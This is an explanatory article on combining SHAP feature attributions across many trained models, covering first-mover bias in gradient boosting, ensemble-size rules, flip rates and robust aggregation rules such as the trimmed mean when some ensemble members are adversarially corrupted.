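# Combining feature attributions across many models, and what happens when some of the models are corrupted

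## Feature attributions, ensembles and corrupted members

A feature attribution is a number that measures how much one input to a predictive model contributed to the model's output. A lender can use attributions to explain why it refused a loan. If income accounts for most of an applicant's low score, the lender gives income as the reason in the refusal notice. Suppose the lender retrains the model on the same data and changes only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. The new model predicts defaults just as well as the old one, but the applicant's debt-to-income ratio now has the largest attribution, so the lender would give a different reason for refusing the same application.

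Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, simulated a lender of this kind. They generated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated income features and three unrelated ones, and trained 25 models with XGBoost, a widely used program that builds a model from a sequence of decision trees. For 43.2% of the 6,602 refused applicants, the top reason depended on which model the lender consulted. Salary and bonus changed places most often. The paper's introduction also says that income and debt-to-income ratio each come top about half the time, but gives no data for this. In the paper's test of that pair on synthetic credit records, the order flipped 8% of the time. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025), a case study of credit-card defaults in Taiwan, found steady rankings for the strongest and weakest predictors, and cautions lenders against treating a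 highly ranked feature as a consistent driver of decisions when its rank is unstable.

One remedy is to train many models, compute the feature attributions of each and combine them. The M separately trained models are the members of the ensemble, and the combined value for each feature is its consensus attribution. A plain average works well when no member is corrupted. If an adversary controls some of the members, the choice of combining rule matters, and if the adversary controls most of them, even the usual robust rules fail.

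### SHAP values and global importance

Most of the work on consensus attributions uses SHAP values, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, derived from the Shapley value, a rule in game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Here the players are features and the payoff is a prediction. Write v(S) for the model's expected output given only the features in the set S. With P features in all, forming the set N, the SHAP value of feature j is

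$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(P-|S|-1)!}{P!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The term in brackets is the change in expected output when feature j is added to the set S. The weights average that change over every order in which the features could be added. For each case, the features' SHAP values add up to the prediction minus the average prediction.

In an invented example with two features, a model's average predicted risk of default is 10%. The prediction rises to 16% given only an applicant's income, to 14% given only the debt ratio, and to 24% given both. Income raises the prediction by 6 points if it is added first and by 10 if it is added second, so its SHAP value is the average, 8. The debt ratio raises it by 4 points if added first and by 8 if added second, so its SHAP value is 6. The two SHAP values sum to 14 points, the difference between 10% and 24%.

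*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) applies this calculation to refusal notices. It compares a refused applicant with applicants who passed, swaps in the refused applicant's data one block of related fields at a time, and averages each block's effect on the score over all the replacement orders. The block with the largest average becomes the leading candidate reason for the refusal. With six blocks, each comparison takes 64 model evaluations, one for each combination of swapped and unswapped blocks.

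The formula does not specify what it means for a feature to be absent. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes two conventions. An interventional SHAP value replaces absent features with values from reference data, regardless of the other features, while a conditional one uses only values that fit the features already given. The two agree only when the features are independent. Members must therefore use the same convention and comparable reference data, or the consensus will average different kinds of quantities.

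SHAP values describe one case at a time. To rank features for a whole dataset, analysts usually take the mean absolute SHAP value, called global importance:

$$\bar I_j=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl|\phi_j^{(i)}\bigr|,$$

where i runs over n cases. The absolute value keeps a feature that raises some people's risk and lowers other people's from cancelling to zero.

The name DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP) refers to two procedures that take the absolute value at different stages, which can change the consensus. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) sets out the full procedure, which averages the members' signed SHAP values case by case. The definition in *The Attribution Impossibility* averages the members' global importances, which are already absolute. If two members give the same applicant +8 and −8 for income, signed averaging yields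 0 and absolute averaging yields 8.

### The Rashomon set

Averaging over models makes sense only if there are many acceptable models to average. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) uses the name Rashomon effect for the situation in which many different models explain a dataset equally well. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) makes the idea exact. Fix a reference model and a tolerance ε. The Rashomon set contains every model in the chosen class whose expected loss, its average prediction error on new data, exceeds that of the reference model by no more than ε:

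$$\mathcal R(\varepsilon)=\{f\in\mathcal F:\ \mathbb E\,L(f,Z)\le \mathbb E\,L(f_{\mathrm{ref}},Z)+\varepsilon\}.$$

If the reference loss is 0.30 and ε is 0.01, any model with a loss of 0.31 or less belongs to the set. Models in the set can use different features, and they often do when features are collinear, meaning so strongly correlated that one can replace another.

An ensemble of M members is a sample from this set. DASH draws its sample by training 200 models with varied settings, keeping those whose validation score is within a fixed margin of the best, and choosing at most 30 that differ in the features they use. The consensus describes what models of this class tend to learn from the data. It may differ from the attributions of the lender's deployed model, which DASH does not change.

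### What "ensemble explanation" can mean

Three different procedures share this name. The one discussed here is averaging over models, where each member makes its own predictions and has its own attributions, and the attributions are combined afterwards. The members can be different kinds of model. For example, *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) averages attributions from a nearest-neighbour classifier, a random forest and a neural network, after rescaling the network's attributions to make all three comparable.

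Attributions can also be averaged over several explanation methods applied to a single model. Rieger and Hansen (2020), in *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations*, averaged three methods for an image classifier. The average resisted manipulation better than the individual methods, even when the attacker knew which methods it included. However, their attacker could alter only the image, not the network, and they cite earlier work in which attacks on the network's weights carried over to every explanation method considered. When a model is corrupted, averaging several explanations of it is a weaker defence than averaging one explanation from each of several models. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) also combines three methods for one neural network. It penalises features whose attributions differ in sign between methods, because opposite values would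 cancel in a plain mean and make the feature look irrelevant.

The remaining procedure averages the members' predictions and explains the result as if it came from one model. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) recommends this procedure. It argues that averaging the importances of sub-models reduces the variance of the estimate but cannot remove the error caused by each sub-model's mediocre predictions, whereas the averaged model predicts better.

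The Shapley formula is linear in the model's output, so averaging the members' signed SHAP values gives the same result as computing SHAP values for their averaged prediction, provided that the reference data and output scale match. The two results can differ for global importance, which uses absolute values, and for any rule that discards members. The difference matters for security because explaining an averaged prediction yields only one number per feature, so the attributions of corrupted members can't be trimmed.

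### Mean, trimmed mean and median

The combining rules work on one feature at a time. Each takes the M values that the members give for that feature and returns one. The mean adds them and divides by M. The trimmed mean sorts them, discards the g smallest and the g largest, and averages the rest:

$$T_g=\frac{1}{M-2g}\sum_{i=g+1}^{M-g}x_{(i)},$$

where x₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest value. The mean and the median are its two extremes, as Oliveira, Orenstein and Rico (2025), in *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean*, point out. Setting g to zero gives the mean, and trimming until only one or two values remain gives the median.

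In an invented example, five uncorrupted members give a feature the attributions 0.40, 0.44, 0.45, 0.46 and 0.50. One member is then corrupted, and its attribution changes from 0.45 to 40. The table shows the resulting calculation.

| Rule | Five honest values | One value replaced by 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.45 | 8.36 |
| Trimmed mean, g = 1 | 0.45 | 0.467 |
| Median | 0.45 | 0.46 |

If the absurd value were 4,000, the mean would exceed 800, but the trimmed mean and the median would not change. Both still differ slightly from their results before the corruption, because it replaced an uncorrupted value in the middle of the sample with a false one at the top. An estimate's breakdown point is the share of corrupted values needed to push it arbitrarily far, and a later section works this out for each rule.

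### Stability and flip rate

Stability is agreement between the rankings from repeated runs of the same procedure. Caraker and colleagues measure it with the Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings position by position and equals 1 when they are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. For R runs, stability is the average over all pairs of runs:

$$\text{Stability}=\frac{2}{R(R-1)}\sum_{r<r'}\rho_S\bigl(\bar I^{(r)},\bar I^{(r')}\bigr).$$

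A stability score can be high even when the top feature changes. If two rankings of 50 features differ only in the order of the top two, their Spearman correlation is about 0.9999, but a refusal notice that cites the top feature would change. Stability also doesn't measure correctness, since a procedure that always ranked features alphabetically would score a perfect 1.

Attributions can also vary between runs when the model stays the same. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) describes an applicant whose top three reasons for refusal had no overlap between two explanations of the same trained model. The SHAP estimator uses random sampling, and a second sample gave a different answer. For tree models, an exact algorithm called TreeSHAP avoids most of this noise, so the remaining variation between runs comes mainly from the models.

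The flip rate looks at a single pair of features. It is the probability that two independently built models, or two independently built consensuses, rank the pair in opposite orders. Let p be the probability that one of them puts feature A above feature B, and ignore ties. A flip occurs if the first puts A on top and the second B, or the reverse, so

$$\text{flip rate}=p(1-p)+(1-p)p=2p(1-p).$$

The flip rate peaks at 50% when p = 0.5, and falls to 18% at p = 0.9 and about 2% at p = 0.99. It is zero at both p = 1 and p = 0, so a consensus that always gets a pair wrong never flips.

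*The Attribution Impossibility* uses "flip rate" in more than one sense. In Caraker and colleagues' survey of public datasets, it is the share of models that rank a pair of features in the less common order, which at p = 0.9 is 10% rather than 18%. For features whose true importance differs, it also means the probability that the consensus ranks them in the wrong order. The 43.2% from the simulated lender is the share of applicants whose top reason is not the same in all 25 models, so it is not a flip rate in any of these senses. That share can be high even when any two models usually agree. If each model independently gave an applicant the usual reason 98% of the time, the chance of at least one exception among 25 would be 1 − 0.98²⁵, or about 40%.

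### The threat model

An adversary replaces the attributions of k of the M members with values they choose. Those k members are corrupted, the other M − k are honest, and k/M is the contamination share. "Honest" means only that the attributions come from the training procedure as intended; honest members can disagree and can be wrong. The adversary may know every honest value and the combining rule in advance, and can coordinate all k replacements. The person combining the values sees M numbers per feature and does not know which are false. An adversary who knows the honest values and the rule can shift the result more with false values just inside the range the rule keeps than with an obvious outlier such as 40.

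Oliveira and colleagues analyse the trimmed mean under an equivalent assumption, adversarial contamination, in which an adversary may change up to a fixed fraction of the sample arbitrarily. The adversary therefore also chooses which honest values to remove. In the example above, replacing 0.40 with a huge number raises the median from 0.45 to 0.46, while replacing 0.50 with the same number leaves it at 0.45.

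Random faults are milder than coordinated corruption because they aren't directed at a particular result. Caraker and colleagues list hardware failures alongside corrupted training data and adversarial seeds as reasons to prefer a robust rule, but hardware failures are random in this sense. Among 25 members, five random faults might put three values far too high and two far too low, and trimming three values from each end would remove them all. If five coordinated values were all too high, the same trimming would leave two of them.

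Peter Huber's mixture model, the classical starting point of robust statistics, lies between these cases. Each value is drawn independently, from the honest distribution with probability 1 − ε and from a contaminating distribution with probability ε. The contaminating distribution can be arbitrary, but it cannot depend on the honest values in the sample. The number of bad values is random. With 25 members and ε = 0.2, its mean is five and its standard deviation is two. The adversary considered here controls exactly k members and sees the honest values before choosing its own, so a guarantee proved only for Huber's model does not automatically carry over.

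Checking each member's predictive accuracy is also not enough to exclude corrupted members. Sarpong and Commey survey attacks that make a model's attributions misleading while preserving its accuracy.

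## Why equally good models give different attributions

Collinear features can replace one another, so small chance differences in training determine which one a model uses. The choice hardly changes the predictions, but it changes the SHAP values, which attribute the predictions to whichever feature the model relies on.

### How boosted trees concentrate credit

In gradient boosting, the method behind XGBoost, the first tree fits the target y. Each later tree fits the residuals, the errors that remain after all the earlier trees:

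$$r_t=y-\sum_{s<t}h_s(x),$$

where hₛ(x) is the contribution of tree s.

Suppose a lender's data include salary and bonus, which are strongly correlated and equally useful for predicting default. At the first split, both would reduce error by almost the same amount, and the model picks salary because of a chance difference in the sampled rows. The tree removes part of salary's signal from the residuals, which also makes bonus less useful because the two overlap. According to Caraker and colleagues, salary keeps a slight edge in what remains, so later trees split on it more often. Over hundreds of trees this edge accumulates until salary, which they call the first-mover, has most of the splits and SHAP importance. If the first split had used bonus, bonus would be the first-mover in a model that predicts about as well. Letting each tree see only a random subset of the features weakens the effect,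 since bonus can take the split when salary is left out, but does not remove it.

The claim that salary keeps its advantage is the least certain step, because fitting salary also reduces the signal left in salary. Suppose the target is the sum of the two features, each with variance 1 and with correlation ρ between them, and the first step subtracts a straight-line fit of b times salary. The residuals then have covariance 1 + ρ − b with salary and 1 + ρ − bρ with bonus. The covariance with bonus is larger, so the next step would choose bonus. Trees fit steps rather than straight lines, and a second split on salary at a new threshold can still help, so this calculation does not settle what boosted trees do. The case for the first-mover effect therefore has to rest on experiments.

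*First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* reports the most direct experiment, which used a group of five equally important features with a correlation of 0.9. As the number of trees in a single model grew, the leading feature's share of the group's importance rose steadily. The share stayed flat when the same number of trees was split among independently trained models and their attributions were averaged.

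The paper also tested one very large model of about 15,000 trees. Its stability across repeated runs fell from 0.955 with uncorrelated features to 0.927 at ρ = 0.95, and credit within the correlated groups became more uneven. This decline is better evidence of a first-mover effect than the model's low stability is. Even with uncorrelated features, the large model was less stable and predicted worse than an ordinary tuned model, so first-movers cannot explain all of its instability.

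### How large the imbalance is

*The Attribution Impossibility* derives a formula for the imbalance. Once a model has accounted for salary, a fraction 1 − ρ² of bonus's variance remains. The derivation assumes that the two features win splits in the proportion 1 to 1 − ρ². With T trees of one split each, the split counts are

$$n_{\text{first}}=\frac{T}{2-\rho^2},\qquad n_{\text{other}}=\frac{(1-\rho^2)\,T}{2-\rho^2}.$$

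If attributions are also proportional to split counts, the ratio between the first-mover's attribution and the other feature's is

$$\frac{\phi_{\text{first}}}{\phi_{\text{other}}}=\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}.$$

At a correlation of ρ = 0.9, a model of 100 trees would split on salary 84 times and on bonus 16 times, a ratio of 5.26. The ratio grows without limit as the correlation approaches 1.

Caraker and colleagues compared the formula with 100-tree XGBoost models trained on 2,000 synthetic cases with two groups of five correlated features. The table gives the ratio of split counts over 30 seeds, not the ratio of SHAP values.

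| Tree depth | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.7 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (stumps) | 1.28 | 1.32 | 1.42 | 1.99 | 2.16 |
| 3 | 1.19 | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.30 | 1.32 |
| 6 | 1.65 | 1.67 | 1.74 | 1.90 | 2.03 |
| 10 | 2.23 | 2.25 | 2.28 | 2.49 | 2.62 |
| Formula | 1.10 | 1.33 | 1.96 | 5.26 | 10.26 |

At high correlation the formula greatly overstates the imbalance, partly because a stump, a tree with a single split, only divides cases in two. The best such split captures 2/π, or about 64%, of the variance of a normally distributed feature. Replacing ρ² in the formula with αρ², with α fitted at 0.60, gives a ratio of 1.95 at ρ = 0.9, close to the measured 1.99, but at ρ = 0.3 it gives 1.06, compared with a measured 1.28. Trees of depth 3 use several features each, which spreads the splits across the group. At depth 10 the ratio already exceeds 2 at ρ = 0.3, so much of the imbalance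 at that depth has little to do with correlation.

Attributions are also only approximately proportional to split counts. In the Breast Cancer data described below, SHAP importance per split had a coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by mean) of 0.35 for stumps and 0.66 for trees of depth 6.

If two features are equally likely to be the first-mover, two independent models disagree about the features' order half the time, whether the ratio is 1.3 or 5.26. Caraker and colleagues tested 27 combinations of learning rate, depth and number of trees at ρ = 0.9, and the lowest flip rate they found was 47.2%. In another synthetic experiment in the same paper, they report 18.7% for single models at that correlation and do not explain the difference.

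### Lasso, random forests and neural networks

Lasso is a linear regression with a penalty on the sum of the absolute coefficients. Caraker and colleagues give an idealised account in which Lasso keeps one feature from each correlated group and sets the others to zero, so the ratio is infinite at any correlation above zero. They did not test this, and it is too strong as a general claim. Suppose again that the target is the sum of salary and bonus, and that Lasso minimises half the mean squared error plus λ times the penalty. With unlimited data, both features get the coefficient 1 − λ/(1 + ρ) as long as that is positive, so Lasso keeps both. Lasso is more likely to drop one when the correlation is so high that which one it keeps depends on sampling noise.

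A random forest trains each tree on its own random sample of the data rather than on the residuals of earlier trees, so the features chosen by earlier trees don't influence later ones. If T trees each make one split, choosing at random among m interchangeable features, each feature gets T/m splits on average, with random deviations of order √T. The ratio between any two features' split counts therefore tends to 1 as the forest grows. For example, with 1,000 trees and two features, each feature gets about 500 splits, with a standard deviation of about 16.

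Models with similar attribution scores can still rank features differently. In the synthetic tests in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, repeated random forests had a stability of 0.978 at ρ = 0.9, but their agreement on the top five features was only 0.375.

In a neural network, which does not fit residuals in sequence, the random starting weights break the symmetry between correlated features, and training can then amplify the difference. The resulting ratio between the features' attributions depends on the network's architecture, and there is no general formula for it.

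### Why no single ranking can satisfy every model

The formulas differ between model classes, but Caraker and colleagues also prove a theorem that applies to all of them. It concerns three properties of a feature ranking:

- It is faithful if it puts A above B whenever the model's attribution for A is larger.
- It is stable if it is the same ranking for every model, a stricter requirement than the rank correlation called stability elsewhere.
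- It is complete if it puts one feature of every pair above the other, with no ties.

The theorem assumes that two models in the class, f and f′, order some pair of features differently. It concludes that no ranking can have all three properties. The proof takes four lines:

1. Let f give A the larger attribution and f′ give B the larger attribution.
2. A complete ranking must put one of them on top. Say it is A; the other case works the same way.
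3. A stable ranking then puts A above B for f′ too.
4. Faithfulness to f′ requires B above A, which is a contradiction.

The proof is also written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. It needed no assumption beyond the conflicting pair of models. The Lean files also cover the ratio 1/(1 − ρ²), but there the split counts are assumed as axioms, so the check shows only that the ratio follows from those counts. The measured ratios show that XGBoost often does not produce them. The formal work also exposed two contradictions in the original axioms. One axiom had required every feature in a group to be the first-mover equally often in any collection of models, which is false for a collection of identical models.

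How much the theorem matters in practice depends on how often models conflict. Conflict is easy to construct when two features, A and B, are perfectly interchangeable. Swapping the roles of A and B inside any model that favours A gives a new model that has the same expected loss but favours B.

The training procedure must also be able to produce both models. Without random sampling of rows or columns, XGBoost produced the same model for every seed. Training 50 models on different 80% samples of the data, with the seed fixed, brought the differences back.

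Real features are rarely interchangeable, and correlation alone does not make their order unstable. Lending Club's loan data contain three pairs of correlated features, including age and length of credit history (ρ = 0.86), but none of the pairs had an unstable order. Age contributed about three times as much as length of credit history, and the differences between models were too small to reverse that order.

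In a synthetic test at ρ = 0.5, two features with equal effects had a flip rate of 50%. A difference of 0.1 between their coefficients cut the rate to 19%, and a difference of 0.2 removed the flips. At ρ = 0.9, the paper reports conflicting flip rates for a difference of 0.2, with 48% in one table and zero in another. It is therefore unclear how large the difference must be to prevent flips at high correlation.

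### How common the disagreement is

Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets, most of them from a standard machine-learning benchmark. On each dataset, they trained 20 XGBoost models with different seeds and examined every pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 in absolute value. They called a pair unstable if more than 10% of the models (at least three of the 20) ranked the two features in the less common order. They found at least one unstable pair in 52 datasets, or 68% (95% confidence interval 56% to 77%). The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among the rest. Datasets with more features have more pairs, and a dataset needs only one unstable pair to be counted.

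Twenty is a small number of models for this purpose. If a pair's true minority share is 10%, the chance that at least three of 20 models fall in the minority is only 32%. If the true share is 15%, the chance is 60%. The paper concludes that 68% is a conservative lower bound.

However, a pair can also look unstable when it is not. A pair with a true share of 5% has a 7.5% chance of looking unstable. In a dataset with 20 such pairs, the chance that at least one looks unstable is 79% if we treat the pairs as independent. The survey shows that disagreement is common in benchmark data, but 68% is better read as a rough estimate than as a minimum.

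The Breast Cancer Wisconsin dataset describes 569 tumour samples with 30 measurements of cell nuclei, many of which are different measures of size. Worst perimeter and worst area, which describe the largest nuclei in each sample, have a correlation of 0.98. Across 50 XGBoost models, their flip rate was 48%, close to the maximum of 50%. Their average importances were 0.940 and 0.901, so neither was clearly more important. Mean area and mean concave points, which have a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importances, had a flip rate of only 2%.

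In this experiment each seed also changed the split between training and test data, and 162 of the 435 possible pairs were unstable. With the training and test data fixed, the number fell to 102, so changes in the data accounted for a substantial part of the instability.

Neural networks disagreed more. Across 20 networks trained on the Breast Cancer data, 380 feature pairs (87%) were unstable. The attributions came from KernelSHAP, which estimates SHAP values by sampling, so some of the disagreement could have come from the estimator. As a control, one network's attributions were recomputed 20 times, each time with a different background sample of 50 cases. Only 47 pairs (11%) were unstable, and with 200 background cases the figure fell to 4%. Worst perimeter and worst area had a flip rate of 40% across the networks but never changed order in the control. Sampling noise therefore explains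 little of the disagreement, though the control does not address differences in test data.

Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023) removed that source of variation in an independent study, *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*. They trained 100 small networks on each of three tabular datasets, including Breast Cancer. Within each dataset, the networks were trained on the same data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. They kept the networks whose accuracy was within 5% of the best. All 100 Breast Cancer networks qualified, and their outputs were almost identical, with an average distance of 0.0019 on a scale from 0 to 1.

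Müller and colleagues then compared the attributions of every pair of networks on held-out cases that both labelled the same way. With most attribution methods and distance measures, some pairs had similar attributions and others had very different ones. The differences were smallest for gradient-based attributions on the simpler tabular datasets, measured by Euclidean distance. Comparing the top-ranked features usually showed larger differences. The study reports histograms rather than a flip rate, so its results cannot confirm the 87%. They do show that changing only the starting weights can change attributions while leaving predictions almost unchanged.

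### The shape of the values across members

The first-mover account also predicts that one feature's attributions will cluster around two values across the members of an ensemble, rather than form a bell curve. Salary's attribution is high in members where salary is the first-mover and low in members where bonus is. With two interchangeable features, about half the members fall in each cluster. With five, only about a fifth of the members give any one feature its high value, which pulls the median towards the low cluster.

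The distance between the clusters depends on the ratio. Suppose salary and bonus share 100 points of importance in every member. The idealised ratio of 5.26 puts salary's clusters at 84 and 16, and no member is near the mean of 50. The measured ratios would put the clusters at about 67 and 33 for stumps (ratio 1.99) and about 57 and 43 for depth 3 (ratio 1.30). Other differences between members blur the clusters. If the clusters are equally large bell curves with the same standard deviation, they form two separate peaks only when their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. At depth 3, that requires a standard deviation below about 6.5 points.

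No published experiment has measured this two-cluster shape directly, and the nearest test does not support it as a general rule. Caraker and colleagues used 50 models trained on the Breast Cancer dataset and tested, for each of 435 pairs of features, whether the difference between the two attributions followed a normal distribution across models. They found no clear departure from normality in 412 pairs (p > 0.10). The other 23 are fewer than the roughly 44 expected by chance if every pair were normal. However, most of the pairs are not close substitutes, and 50 models may be too few to reveal clusters that overlap heavily. The two-cluster shape remains an inference from the first-mover account, most plausible for features that are nearly interchangeable.

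## What averaging over models achieves

When some members have higher attributions for salary and others for bonus, averaging cancels much of the difference. Suppose salary has 67 points of importance in half the members and 33 in the other half, as the measured ratio for stumps implies. Every member is then 17 points from the mean of 50. If the members' errors are independent, the average of 25 members has a standard deviation of 3.4 points.

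### The variance of an average

Write member i's attribution for a feature as μ + eᵢ, where μ is the long-run mean over datasets and seeds and eᵢ is the member's deviation from it. Let each deviation have variance σ², and let any two deviations have correlation r. The variance of a sum is the total of all the variances and covariances. With M members there are M variances of σ² and M(M − 1) covariances of rσ², so

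$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar x)=\frac{M\sigma^2+M(M-1)\,r\sigma^2}{M^2}=\sigma^2\left(r+\frac{1-r}{M}\right).$$

If the errors are independent, r is zero and the variance is σ²/M. Otherwise, adding members shrinks only the second term, and the variance never falls below rσ². In the salary example, if the correlation were 0.3, the average of 25 members would have a standard deviation of 9.7 points instead of 3.4. An unlimited number of members would reduce it only to 9.3.

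Members share error mainly because they share training data. If bonus happens to predict default unusually well among the sampled applicants, every member will tend to overrate it. If the dataset is fixed and the seeds are independent, r is zero, and the average converges to the mean attribution for that dataset. But if a lender wants to know whether the ranking would hold for a new sample of applicants, r is positive, and reseeding can't reduce it.

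### How many members a pair needs

To rank two features, what matters is the difference between their attributions. Let Δ be the true mean difference, and from here on let σ be the standard deviation of the difference in a single member. If members are independent and the averaged difference is roughly normal, the consensus puts the pair in the wrong order with probability

$$\Pr(\text{wrong order})\approx\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta\sqrt M}{\sigma}\right),$$

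where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. For this to be at most 5%, Δ√M/σ must be at least 1.645. Squaring gives the ensemble-size rule in *The Attribution Impossibility*:

$$M\ \ge\ 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

A pair with Δ/σ = 0.5 needs 11 members. Caraker and colleagues estimate a ratio of about 0.15 for worst perimeter and worst area in the Breast Cancer data, so that pair needs about 120 members (2.71/0.0225). Two independent consensuses of that size would still disagree about the pair 9.5% of the time (2 × 0.05 × 0.95).

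Even a little shared error can also prevent averaging from ordering a close pair reliably. At a ratio of 0.15, if the correlation between members' differences is above about 0.8%, no number of members can bring the chance of a wrong order down to 5%.

A small pilot also can't reliably show how many models a close pair needs. Caraker and colleagues recommend estimating Δ and σ from five models, but the estimate of Δ/σ then has a standard error of about 0.45. If the true ratio is 0.15, an estimate one standard error too high would be 0.6, which implies that eight models are enough when 120 are needed.

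Caraker and colleagues tested the normal approximation for single models on 1,325 correlated pairs from six datasets. It predicted flip rates well when Δ/σ was at least 0.5. Below 0.5, it predicted an average flip rate of 40%, but the measured average was 18%. These are the pairs for which the rule gives large ensemble sizes, so those sizes are rough estimates.

### The promised flip rates

In Caraker and colleagues' comparison of methods on synthetic data, averaging 25 models cut the flip rate for correlated features by a factor of four or five compared with single models. The rate fell from 16.0% to 3.8% at ρ = 0.5, from 16.4% to 3.1% at ρ = 0.7, and from 18.7% to 3.7% at ρ = 0.9. These results do not support the statement in their summary that averaging at least 25 models brings the flip rate below 1%. Resampling the data used to explain one model brought no improvement, because it leaves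 the model unchanged.

For the closest Breast Cancer pair, 25 models were far too few. The table compares the measured flip rates with those calculated for two independent ensembles, assuming Δ/σ = 0.15.

| Members averaged | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured flip rate | 44.8% | 46.6% | 43.8% | 45.2% | 29.8% | 0% |
| Calculated for fresh ensembles | 49% | 49% | 47% | 43% | 35% | 25% |

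The measurements roughly follow the calculation until the last column. Caraker and colleagues drew all these ensembles from a pool of only 50 trained models. Drawing 50 models from that pool without replacement always gives the same 50, so the flip rate must be zero whatever the features are. This is the most likely explanation for the 0%, which therefore doesn't measure how often two fresh ensembles of 50 would disagree. The 29.8% is probably also too low, because two random groups of 25 from the pool share about 12 models.

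Caraker and colleagues also describe the full pool's order, which puts worst perimeter slightly ahead of worst area, as the true one. If Δ/σ is 0.15, the gap between the two features is only about 1.06 standard errors with 50 models, so it could easily have arisen by chance.

### Features that are exactly interchangeable

When two features have exactly the same mean attribution, Δ is zero and the ensemble-size rule gives no finite size. The averaged gap still shrinks in proportion to 1/√M, but it is as likely to be positive as negative. Because a ranking depends only on the sign, two consensuses of 1,000 members each disagree about the pair half the time, just as two single models do. The fall in disagreement to 3% or 4% in the synthetic comparison must therefore come from pairs that were not exactly interchangeable in the data used.

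Caraker and colleagues prove that DASH gives such features equal attributions, but only for a balanced ensemble, in which every feature of a correlated group is the first-mover equally often. The proof also assumes that attributions are proportional to split counts, with the same constant in every model. Random seeds rarely produce a balanced ensemble. An ensemble of 25 models can't be balanced for a pair of features, because 25 is odd. For a group of five features, the chance that each is the first-mover in exactly five of the 25 models is about 0.2%.

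A practical consensus therefore needs an explicit rule for declaring ties. Caraker and colleagues propose a Z-test, which divides the averaged difference by its standard error:

$$Z=\frac{|\bar x_A-\bar x_B|}{s/\sqrt M},$$

where s is the standard deviation of the difference across members. If Z is below 1.96, the two features count as tied. For exactly interchangeable features this gives a tie about 95% of the time, and the chance that two independent consensuses assert opposite orders falls from 50% to about 0.1%.

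However, many real differences also become ties. At Δ/σ = 0.15, an ensemble of 120 members meets the 5% rule, yet the Z-test would still give a tie about 62% of the time. In a tie, a lender who must name one main reason for a refusal would have to cite both features or choose between them on other grounds.

To save computation, Caraker and colleagues suggest starting with five models and training more, up to 25, only if the order of some feature pairs is still in doubt. They estimate that this takes an average of about 12 models per dataset. Testing repeatedly is more likely to produce a false order than testing once, so they present the scheme as a heuristic.

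### The DASH pipeline

Averaging needs only independently trained models. The full DASH procedure in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* adds rules for choosing the models and checking the result. It has five stages:

1. **Train.** Fit 200 XGBoost models with randomly chosen settings, such as tree depths from 3 to 12. Each tree sees only 10% to 50% of the features, which forces different models to rely on different members of a correlated group.
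2. **Filter.** Keep the models that score close to the best on validation data, about 46 of the 200 in the synthetic tests at ρ = 0.9.
3. **Select.** Start with the best model, then repeatedly add the one least similar to those already chosen, judged by how much each feature improves the model's splits. Stop at 30 models, or earlier if every remaining candidate closely resembles one already chosen. This usually leaves about 12, and the preference for unusual models also has consequences for security.
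4. **Average.** Compute SHAP values for each chosen model on cases that played no part in training or selection, and average them case by case.
5. **Check.** For each feature, divide the typical standard deviation of its SHAP values across models by its consensus importance. The result is the Feature Stability Index, and a high value is meant to warn of disagreement between models.

The check in the last stage, a plot of importance against the index, is less useful than it looks. Collinear features are supposed to score high on both. In Caraker and colleagues' synthetic data, however, the index ranked features in nearly the reverse order of their true importance, with a rank correlation of about −0.99. Very few features can then score high on both, even though every important feature belonged to a correlated group.

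On the Breast Cancer data, the plot classed worst area and worst perimeter as robust drivers with trustworthy rankings, although single models order these two almost at random. The index compares a feature's variation with its own importance and doesn't account for how close other features are in importance, so it can't show whether a particular order is reliable.

### Benchmark results

Caraker and colleagues compared DASH with several alternatives. The simplest, plain reseeding, averages 30 models with the same settings but different seeds. The single tuned model was the best of 30 candidates, and the very large one had about 15,000 trees. The synthetic data had 50 features in ten groups of five. The table gives stability over 50 repetitions, and both synthetic columns are for ρ = 0.9.

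| Method | Synthetic, linear | Synthetic, nonlinear | Breast Cancer | Superconductor | California Housing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tuned model | 0.958 | 0.811 | 0.376 | 0.840 | 0.969 |
| One very large model | 0.938 | 0.778 | – | 0.721 | – |
| Plain reseeding | 0.977 | 0.857 | 0.862 | 0.924 | 0.977 |
| DASH | 0.977 | 0.887 | 0.925 | 0.964 | 0.978 |

In the linear test, DASH and plain reseeding were equally stable, which is good evidence that the benefit comes from averaging independent models rather than from DASH's selection rules. The improvement from 0.958 to 0.977 looks small because most of the 50 features differ clearly in importance, and even a single model ranks those consistently. Agreement on the top five features improved more, from about 0.55 for a single tuned model to 0.863 for DASH and 0.922 for reseeding.

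On the Breast Cancer dataset, Caraker and colleagues kept the data split fixed, so all the disagreement came from how they trained and chose the models. Stability was only 0.339 even when they picked the best of 200 candidates instead of 30. When many models score almost equally well, the choice of the best one is close to arbitrary, and searching more candidates does not help.

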